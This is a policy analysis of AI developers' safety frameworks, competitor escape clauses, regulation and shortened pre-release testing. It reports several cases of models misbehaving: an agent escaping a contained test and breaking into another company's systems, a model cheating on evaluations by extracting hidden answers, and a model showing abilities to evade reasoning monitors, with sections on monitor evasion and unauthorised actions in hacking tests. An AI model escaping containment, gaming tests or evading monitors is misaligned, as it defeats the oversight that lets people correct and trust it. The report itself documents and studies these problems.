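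Some checks still apply when the risk from other companies' models plays a major part in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. The Risk Report must be approved by Anthropic's board and by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. If Anthropic also judges that the industry's overall risk is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors in the report. The report would therefore provide a record of this reasoning, although Anthropic can redact the public version.

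### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the policy's protections might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which found in a report that the highest of its five security levels was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

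Anthropic argued mainly that if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a reasonable worry, but every developer can make the same argument. Suppose five companies each add one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave four points in place. If all five accept that as a reason to continue, the risk stays at five points.

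Anthropic says the need to comply with the old policy also pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and that it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. A looser policy might not have achieved this. Anthropic is trying to preserve this pressure in the new policy with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. It reported meeting two of them by 2 April, less than six weeks after publishing the policy. This shows some follow-through, but the two goals were to start certain security research projects and to complete an internal report, so meeting them is little evidence of what will happen when a goal conflicts with a launch.

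The timing of the rewrite supports the suspicion that companies drop promises just before those promises become hard to keep. On 10 February Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed the threshold, along with the duty to make a written case that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic said openly that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels. It had also voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same issues, so it did not stop examining the problem altogether.

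This history doesn't fit the normalisation of deviance very well, because Anthropic changed the rule apparently without using the exception. Expected competition explains the change better. The case also counts against the idea that an escape clause will protect a strict rule, since Anthropic had a broad one and still gave up the pause commitment. One reason may be that the clause covered careless rivals but not safeguards that were impossible to build.

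### GovAI's verdict and the critics

Williams and Freund, writing in their own names, at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They still think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that broke a promise to pause would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. It would probably attract less attention if it admitted in a report that the risk was too high and defended the release.

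But Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and the escape clause meant it never strictly had to. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and relied on the clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. The old thresholds also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. They concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow.

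Williams and Freund were less satisfied with the replacement. Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and it must get outside review only under narrow conditions. It could have made commitments that didn't depend on what rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a requirement that the board approve every model above a certain level of capability. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would weaken their own promises without adding new reporting.

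Some critics object mainly to how Anthropic had presented the old commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended the new version on the forum LessWrong in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter replied that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had described it as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The commenter made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements had seemed clear and consistent. If employees did say this, outsiders had good reason to overlook the escape clause. The clause was in the full text, but many people probably judged the policy by what employees told them.

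### Five months of revisions and a crossed threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and some of the changes strengthened it. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand an outside review and to veto the choice of reviewer. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. But it also lets the company restrict the unredacted report to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read it. Anthropic said some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

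Between version 3.0 (February) and version 3.4 (July), the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons became looser in one way and stricter in another. In version 3.0, a model met it by significantly helping expert-backed teams to make weapons far more damaging than Covid-19. In version 3.4, the weapon only has to be about as damaging as Covid-19, but the model must be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that was very helpful to experts but could not replace one might have met the earlier threshold but not the later one.

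Anthropic also revised the threshold for automated AI research twice. Under the February version, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. A company's models can meet the current version in either of two ways. The first is that they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, and also twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, twice the pace means an 81-fold improvement in a year.

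Requiring both comparisons matters when progress would otherwise slow down. Suppose the normal pace is 10 units a year, and a chip shortage would cut it to five. If AI brings it back to 10, AI has doubled the pace, but the threshold isn't met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't suggest. That reason is coherent, but the revision also makes the threshold harder to reach.

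*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Its August Risk Report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

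When an estimate is this close to the threshold, whoever makes the judgement has a lot of discretion. Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met based on forecasts, since it could have waited for clearer evidence. But the declaration also had milder consequences for Anthropic than it would once have had. Under version 3.4, Anthropic responds to the threshold with security research, closer monitoring of AI development and more demanding tests of safeguards. Security strong enough to resist the most capable states is still only a recommendation. We therefore can't tell from the declaration whether Anthropic would have been as candid if admitting it had meant stopping work.

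A company can also do more than its framework requires. Version 3.1 added a statement that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit. In October, Mowshowitz read the company's prospectus to mean it would slow down only if the whole industry did (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The pause counts against the broadest version of Mowshowitz's reading, though Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still argues that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

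### OpenAI's clause and those of other developers

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first meet four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the risk landscape has changed.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
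- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition still allows large cuts to safeguards. If OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%, OpenAI could cut its own to 61% and still be more protective. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. The company could argue that people who want dangerous help will use the rival's model instead. That may be true for requests that either model can answer, but not if OpenAI's model is more capable.

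OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause. The clause requires a public acknowledgement, so the lack of one is better evidence that it has not been used than it would be if OpenAI could use the clause in private. But this shows little about the strength of the review, because OpenAI can also, without invoking the clause, revise the framework or decide that a model falls below the level at which the safeguards apply.

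Google DeepMind and Meta took rivals into account in their 2025 frameworks without writing a separate exception with conditions. DeepMind said that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's most serious risk category applied only to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario, so it would not cover a Meta model if people could already carry out the same attack with another company's model.

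| Framework | What can lower the requirement | Who decides | What outsiders would learn | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, July 2026** | Rivals are close and not demonstrably safe | Chief executive and a responsible officer, plus the board and trust if rivals' risk is a major reason | The reasoning, in a Risk Report with redactions | None, but a new report is due every three to six months |
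| **OpenAI, April 2025** | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from its safety group | That OpenAI has made an adjustment | None stated |
| **Google DeepMind, February 2025** | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | A company governance body | DeepMind aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks | None stated |
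| **Meta, February 2025** | Other available tools already enable the same harm | Senior leaders | Possibly nothing, since the model never enters the category | Not applicable |

xAI took a different approach in August 2025 by setting numerical limits. One was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests in its tests. Readers would notice if xAI raised that number, but the company could still choose easier test questions, which would weaken the requirement while the number stayed the same.

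Unlike a well-run security waiver, none of these clauses has an end date. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards and a rival improved its own six months later, the clause would set no deadline for OpenAI to restore the safeguards it had relaxed.

### California makes companies follow rules they can change

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and comply with them. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, and the state's attorney general enforces it.

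Suppose a company's framework promises six weeks of testing, and a rival launches after the company has done two weeks. Releasing the model then would violate SB 53, but the release may be legal if the company first publishes a revised framework that promises "appropriate" testing instead, and gives its honest reasons. SB 53 sets no minimum length of testing and doesn't require a regulator to approve the revision.

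The law still makes a quiet exception riskier. The company must either break the law or publish a change to its framework that journalists, customers and employees can read. That choice may deter a company that cares about its reputation, and the published versions will give researchers a better record of falling standards.

A company's best-known framework may not be the one the law enforces. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and its Responsible Scaling Policy says it does not use California's definition of catastrophic risk. When Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from this voluntary policy, it therefore may not have changed what California could enforce.

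### Three ways round the EU's rules

The European Union's AI Act has exceptions closer to those in medicine. Before a company sells a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, it must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For many systems, the company carries out this check itself.

Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a national authority authorise a particular high-risk system before its assessment is complete. The authority must have exceptional reasons of public security, protection of life and health, environmental protection, or protection of key industrial and infrastructure assets, so commercial urgency doesn't qualify. The permission is temporary, and the company must finish the assessment without undue delay. In an emergency, the police may start using a system and ask for permission during or after its use. If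 the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results. The authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states about an authorisation, so uses of this exception should be fairly easy to count.

A company can avoid the high-risk rules more easily under Article 6. Software in a sensitive area does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human decision. The provider decides this itself, much as US agencies decide for themselves whether an AI tool is the "principal basis" for a decision. The provider must document its reasoning, and it cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles people.

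The Act also requires these providers to register their exempted systems in a public database. The Commission proposed dropping that requirement in November 2025, but EU negotiators kept it in their May 2026 compromise. If the database works as intended, outsiders can see which companies have exempted themselves, but not whether they were right to do so.

Besides models built solely for scientific research, Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. This exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory. It is harder to apply when an AI agent escapes from a test its developer meant to contain and breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did.

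There is no record yet of how companies use most of these exceptions, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the May compromise moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Because the postponement covers every company, it delays more reviews than many individual authorisations would. It may still be justified, since the technical standards companies need for the assessments were late. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

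### Military waivers

The AI Act does not cover military systems, and the US rules for civilian agencies leave out national security systems. The Pentagon has its own reviews. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before use. The directive includes a conventional waiver, which lets the deputy secretary of defence set aside this review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

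The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is much broader. It calls for the armed forces to have the newest AI models within 30 days of public release. It also creates a board to remove barriers. The board can waive requirements not set by statute, which can include the department's own rules on testing and security approval. The strategy argues that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend.

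Civilian agencies have to justify each waiver, whereas under the Pentagon's strategy, the waiver board exists to reduce delay. Combined with a 30-day target, this should make waivers more common, because a team whose security review takes 60 days will either miss the target or ask for a waiver. But the strategy is only a statement of intent, so it doesn't show how many waivers the board has granted, whether officials dropped important tests or duplicate paperwork, or whether they did the skipped work later. Some of the old requirements may well have been useless.

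### A voluntary test needs no waiver

The voluntary US scheme for testing models before release has the fewest formal exceptions because it imposes no duty on developers. The executive order sets a maximum of 30 days of early access, so a developer could offer two days and stay within the order's wording, or offer none without needing a waiver.

A company that fears a compulsory delay may be more willing to share a model early if it knows the government cannot hold the model back, and two days of testing by hacking specialists may be better than none. But the records would not show a shorter test or a refusal as an exception. To detect whether review is eroding, outsiders would need to know how many days of access the government received for each model, which tests it completed, and how many eligible models it never saw.

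## Reported cases of shortened or skipped testing before AI releases

Developers can usually shorten testing before an AI release without a waiver. Outsiders learn about these cuts from employees who talk to journalists, evaluators who publish how long they had to test, and the dates on safety reports.

### An unapproved trial and an early party

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases in advance. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tried out GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval, months before the model's public launch. The claim came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had heard about the trial from others. Microsoft first denied that the trial had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that a small trial had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that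 the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later.

This is the best established of the reported cases, because Microsoft eventually confirmed it. The trial was small, and one lapse in 2022 is weak evidence of later practice. But the initial denial suggests that Microsoft's spokesman didn't know what the company had tested, so a company's denial may be unreliable until someone has checked the records.

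OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. An anonymous employee told The Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," the employee added (also quoted in techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*). According to the Post, staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, into one week. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week had been enough, but that the company was rethinking how it ran the tests.

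Planning a launch party early proves little, since any big launch needs a date. It matters more whether OpenAI would have moved the date if the tests had gone badly, and nobody outside the company can tell, because it judged the results acceptable. Outside testers also had much longer than a week. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, they tested successive versions from early March, about two and a half months before launch, until late June, six weeks after the public began using the model.

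### Days where GPT-4 had months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to evaluate its new model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources thought OpenAI was rushing to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

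The sources also complained about what the tests covered. To find out how dangerous a model could become if misused, testers can train it further on specialist data, for example about viruses. OpenAI had promised such tests, but the Financial Times found that it had run them only on older, less capable models. Another complaint was that testers often worked on a checkpoint, an intermediate version that the company continues to train. Testers will miss any new ability the model gains after that point.

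OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient, and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard procedure exists for the extra training and that it documents what it does.

The "six months" for GPT-4 and the "days" for o3 probably don't measure the same thing. The six months seem to cover all of OpenAI's testing and safety work on GPT-4, and miclchen found no published figure for how long each outside tester had. The "days" are how long some individual testers had with o3. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had 15 days with o3 by OpenAI's count and three weeks by its own. OpenAI had given METR less time with two earlier models, six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in February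 2025. Testing time probably fell a lot after GPT-4, but much of the drop seems to have come before o3.

OpenAI partly addressed the complaint about extra training when it prepared to release gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method and the results, and OpenAI changed the method in response. This was a demanding test before a release that could not be undone, but it doesn't show that OpenAI runs the same test on models it keeps on its own computers.

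### How long outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators sometimes publish their access dates, so the length of their access is the one part of AI testing that outsiders can roughly measure. miclchen compiled most of the figures below from company and evaluator reports with an AI model's help and then spot-checked them, so a few may be wrong. METR separately reports getting access to GPT-4.5 one week before release and to GPT-5 four weeks before. The last three rows come from METR (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

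| Model | Evaluator | Time before release | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | – |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release, three weeks of work | Began with a checkpoint |
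| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week | Early snapshot (UK institute) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Began with a checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | Two checkpoints |
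| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | No figure given | Final version |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | "Limited", with no figure | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None | None |

A dash means that the source doesn't specify the version. Only GPT-5.6 Sol has a clear statement that the evaluator tested the final model.

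The time evaluators get has not fallen steadily. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, the opposite of the trend the Financial Times report would suggest. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, less than three months later. The samples are very small, and many models are missing because nobody published how long the evaluators had. These omissions could bias the table in either direction, because companies may prefer to publish longer times, while evaluators have a reason to mention a short one when it limits what they can conclude.

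Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive their testers, had little time to assess Opus 4.6 before its release. It received one checkpoint on 24 January and another two days later. Apollo decided that a proper assessment would need new experiments that would take a significant amount of time, so it declined to give one. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without Apollo's independent opinion on deception, though Anthropic and two governments did run their own tests.

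The UK institute completed only some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra. It was studying whether software that reads a model's written reasoning can still catch misbehaviour. Astra followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. The institute concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It could not complete the tests on long, multi-step tasks, which would have given a better idea of whether Astra can evade monitors in practice. The system card mentions the limited testing time but doesn't directly attribute the unfinished tests to it. OpenAI had run its own tests on long tasks and found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to.

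The case of Mythos 5.1 is harder to interpret. Ticong cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test the model before release, although the institute had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5. Neither side has given a reason or ended the cooperation, and haste is only one possible explanation. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported that models took 19 unauthorised actions during its hacking tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and Anthropic had paused some outside hacking evaluations while it tightened containment. Another outside group, METR, did test Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that METR's findings agreed with its own view that the risk from automated AI research was low.

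### What more days would not fix

OpenAI gave METR unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides providing the final version, it let METR read the model's raw reasoning and told it about incidents inside the company. METR still could not reliably measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task (by how long a person would need) that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated so often, for instance by extracting hidden answers, that the estimate ranged from about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure to more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

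METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. An extra month with the same tasks would probably have left the same ambiguity, but tasks that are harder to cheat on would have helped. METR also warns that a future model that seems better behaved may only have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary pre-release testing can't rule this out, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

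Contracts limit what evaluators can publish. OpenAI's standard terms require its written approval before publication and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. METR wrote that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about Sol that depended on non-public information, but that the company's review didn't change METR's conclusions or tone. Such terms could prevent evaluators from publishing complaints about short access, though Apollo's refusal and the UK institute's unfinished tests both appear in the developers' own system cards.

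### Late and missing safety reports

Some developers have released models without publishing test results, which is a different failing from not testing. Three such cases occurred within four months in 2025.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it could publish the card later because the release was "experimental". But within a week, anyone with a free account could use the model.

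OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April without a system card. It told TechCrunch that it would not publish one, because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Heidecke later argued that the model was no more intelligent than o3 and added no new ways to interact with it. That is a sensible reason to shorten the report, but a weaker reason to omit it.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card on 20 August, six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the delay in public, although they work for competitors. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release.

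If the companies' accounts are true, users were no less safe than they would have been with a report on launch day. But the delay denied outsiders the chance to spot a weak test before millions of people had the model. It also removed a deadline for the testers, because a company that publishes its results six weeks after launch can finish the tests in that time, which is hard to do when the results are due at launch. California's SB 53 now requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, though a company can still argue that a modification isn't substantial.

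Chinese companies publish safety results much less often. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine of those results were available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

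Those figures measure what companies publish, and companies may do much of their testing in private. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine of them medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the institute's reported results are anonymised, so readers can't match them to products. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety testing in the system card for DeepSeek's v3.2, but said the company might have tested the model without sharing the results.

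Counting releases also gives a small variant the same weight as a flagship. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of only the largest, it scores one out of eight, even though testing the largest may matter most. Because the count pools almost six years, it can't show whether Chinese companies are publishing more or less than they used to. The count is good evidence that outsiders lack the information to judge most Chinese releases, but it doesn't reliably measure how carefully the companies test.

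### David Robinson's account

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in The Atlantic in October 2026. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks is needed. In his three and a half years there, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

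Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of "iterative deployment", in which it releases a model, watches for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the models become more capable. His example was the attack on Hugging Face. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he thinks new laws alone would not be enough.

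Iterative deployment has merit because millions of users find faults that no test team would think of, and finding them in a weak model does less harm than finding them in a strong one. But this argument depends on each failure being small enough to repair. If every launch carries a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one over 12 launches is about 46%. That may be acceptable if the failure is an embarrassing chatbot, but not if it is a swarm of agents breaking into hospitals. So the disagreement is largely about how bad the next failure could be, and a longer test of the next model would only partly resolve it.

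OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It also told Reuters that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week, which gives this claim some support. But a company can hold back one model and rush the next, so this doesn't contradict Robinson's account of the 12 launches he worked on.

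The published extracts from the essay are about pace and culture, and they don't identify a launch at which OpenAI skipped a required test or overruled its reviewers. Robinson also praised his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices. His account is consistent with staff reviewing in good faith but with too little time, a problem that would be hard to detect from the paperwork.

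### How far the reports support a decline

The accounts of shortened testing for GPT-4o and o3 rely mostly on anonymous employees, who may be the most unhappy ones. They are still not easy to dismiss, because a member of OpenAI's testing team agreed that the schedule for GPT-4o had been tight, and Robinson made a similar complaint about the company in general under his own name. The dozens of articles about these cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most repeat one newspaper investigation or one essay.

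Selective reporting is a bigger problem, because people rarely tell journalists about testing that took the usual time. Most of the detailed accounts also concern OpenAI, which may be more careless than its rivals or may just have more former employees who are willing to talk. A company whose staff never leak would appear to have a clean record. The reports can therefore show that rushed reviews happen, but not what share of reviews are rushed or whether that share is growing.

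OpenAI's point about automation has some merit. Suppose a team of people spends six months, or about 130 working days, trying to get dangerous help from a model. At 200 attempts a day, they make 26,000 attempts. An automated attacker that makes 10,000 attempts a day passes that total on its third day and reaches 50,000 after five. If a flaw shows up once in 20,000 attempts, the team has a 73% chance of finding it in six months, and the automated attacker has a 92% chance in five days.

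However, an automated attacker that never tries the kind of request that exposes a flaw will not find it, no matter how many attempts it makes. A GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some tests, such as a trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, can't go much faster. Automation is a good reason to spend less time on familiar risks, and it could free people to spend more on new ones, though companies may not use the time that way.

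Small updates may also need less testing. A developer that releases an update every month and tests each for two weeks does 24 weeks of testing a year, almost as much as one that spends six months testing a single big release. If each update changes little, most of the earlier results still hold. But someone has to check that the change is small, because version numbers are a poor guide. Opus 4.6 sounds like a minor revision of Opus 4.5, yet Anthropic found it hard to rule out that the new model had crossed a threshold for automating research. Comparing each version only with the last one also risks repeating NASA's mistake with its O-rings, where each accepted problem became the baseline for judging the next.

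Counting unfinished tests would be more informative than counting days, because one model might need only three days of testing while another needs more than three weeks. Evaluators could list the tests they think necessary before each release and afterwards publish how many they completed on the final version. This record would show Apollo's refusal and the UK institute's incomplete work on Astra, as well as any quick review that completed every test.

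### Formal exceptions and compressed reviews

None of these cases involved a formal waiver, and OpenAI's competitor clause does not appear in any of them.

| Case | What gave way | How it happened |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 in Bing, India** | Approval in advance | Microsoft went ahead, and the board approved the trial later |
| **GPT-4o** | Time for internal tests | Compressed review |
| **o3** | Time for some testers | Compressed review |
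| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | A public report at launch | Google labelled the release "experimental" |
| **GPT-4.1** | The system card | OpenAI classed the model as not frontier |
| **Grok 4** | A public report at launch | xAI gave no formal ground |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Time for outside tests | Compressed review |
| **Claude Mythos 5.1** | The UK government's tests | Anthropic declined a voluntary test |

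Of these cases, the GPT-4.1 release is the closest to a recognised exception. OpenAI moved the model into a lower category and treated the usual report as unnecessary, much as federal agencies did when they decided that an AI tool was not high-impact. Google's "experimental" label had a similar effect for a few weeks. Both classifications affected the publication of reports, and neither company claimed that its classification excused it from testing.

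The compressed reviews were effectively expedited reviews, though they weren't labeled that way. At an AI company, nobody has to apply for a faster review, so there are no applications to count. A compressed review can also include every formal step. According to OpenAI's system card for o3, the company's Safety Advisory Group examined the results and determined that the model fell below the "High" threshold in every category. The Preparedness Framework sets no minimum number of days for testing, so a one-week review would comply just as well as a six-month one.

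A written minimum testing period would make shorter tests visible as exceptions. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to setting one, describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. Among the models in the access table with a known figure, only GPT-5 might have met that standard for an outside evaluator. METR got access exactly 20 business days before the release, but its work took three weeks, and it isn't clear whether the access lasted until launch day. The UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the recommended period. Because the standard applies to "most" cases, a company could still argue that a particular model needs less time, but it would have to justify the exception.

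## Releases and training runs held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in 2026, even though a developer that withholds a finished model or stops training the next one loses money and may lose its lead. OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This suggests that commercial pressure was not steadily wearing down the companies' reviews, since such holds should then have become rarer.

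### Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Selected organisations could use it to secure their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

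On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Commercial pressure may have shortened the wait, but a temporary hold should end when the missing protection is ready, and Anthropic did not drop the restriction altogether. It launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September but still reserved the accompanying Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations, as *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) notes. A company also gives up relatively little with this kind of hold, because important customers still get the model and the public hears how powerful it is.

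### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's hold on its Astra model is a better test of whether review can withstand pressure, because the company had written the rule years earlier. The first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set one threshold for releasing a model and another for training it further. Mowshowitz welcomed this in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. A model now counts as "Critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

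| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had paused |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release |
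| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

The paused training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It can make a model much better at both working alone and cheating.

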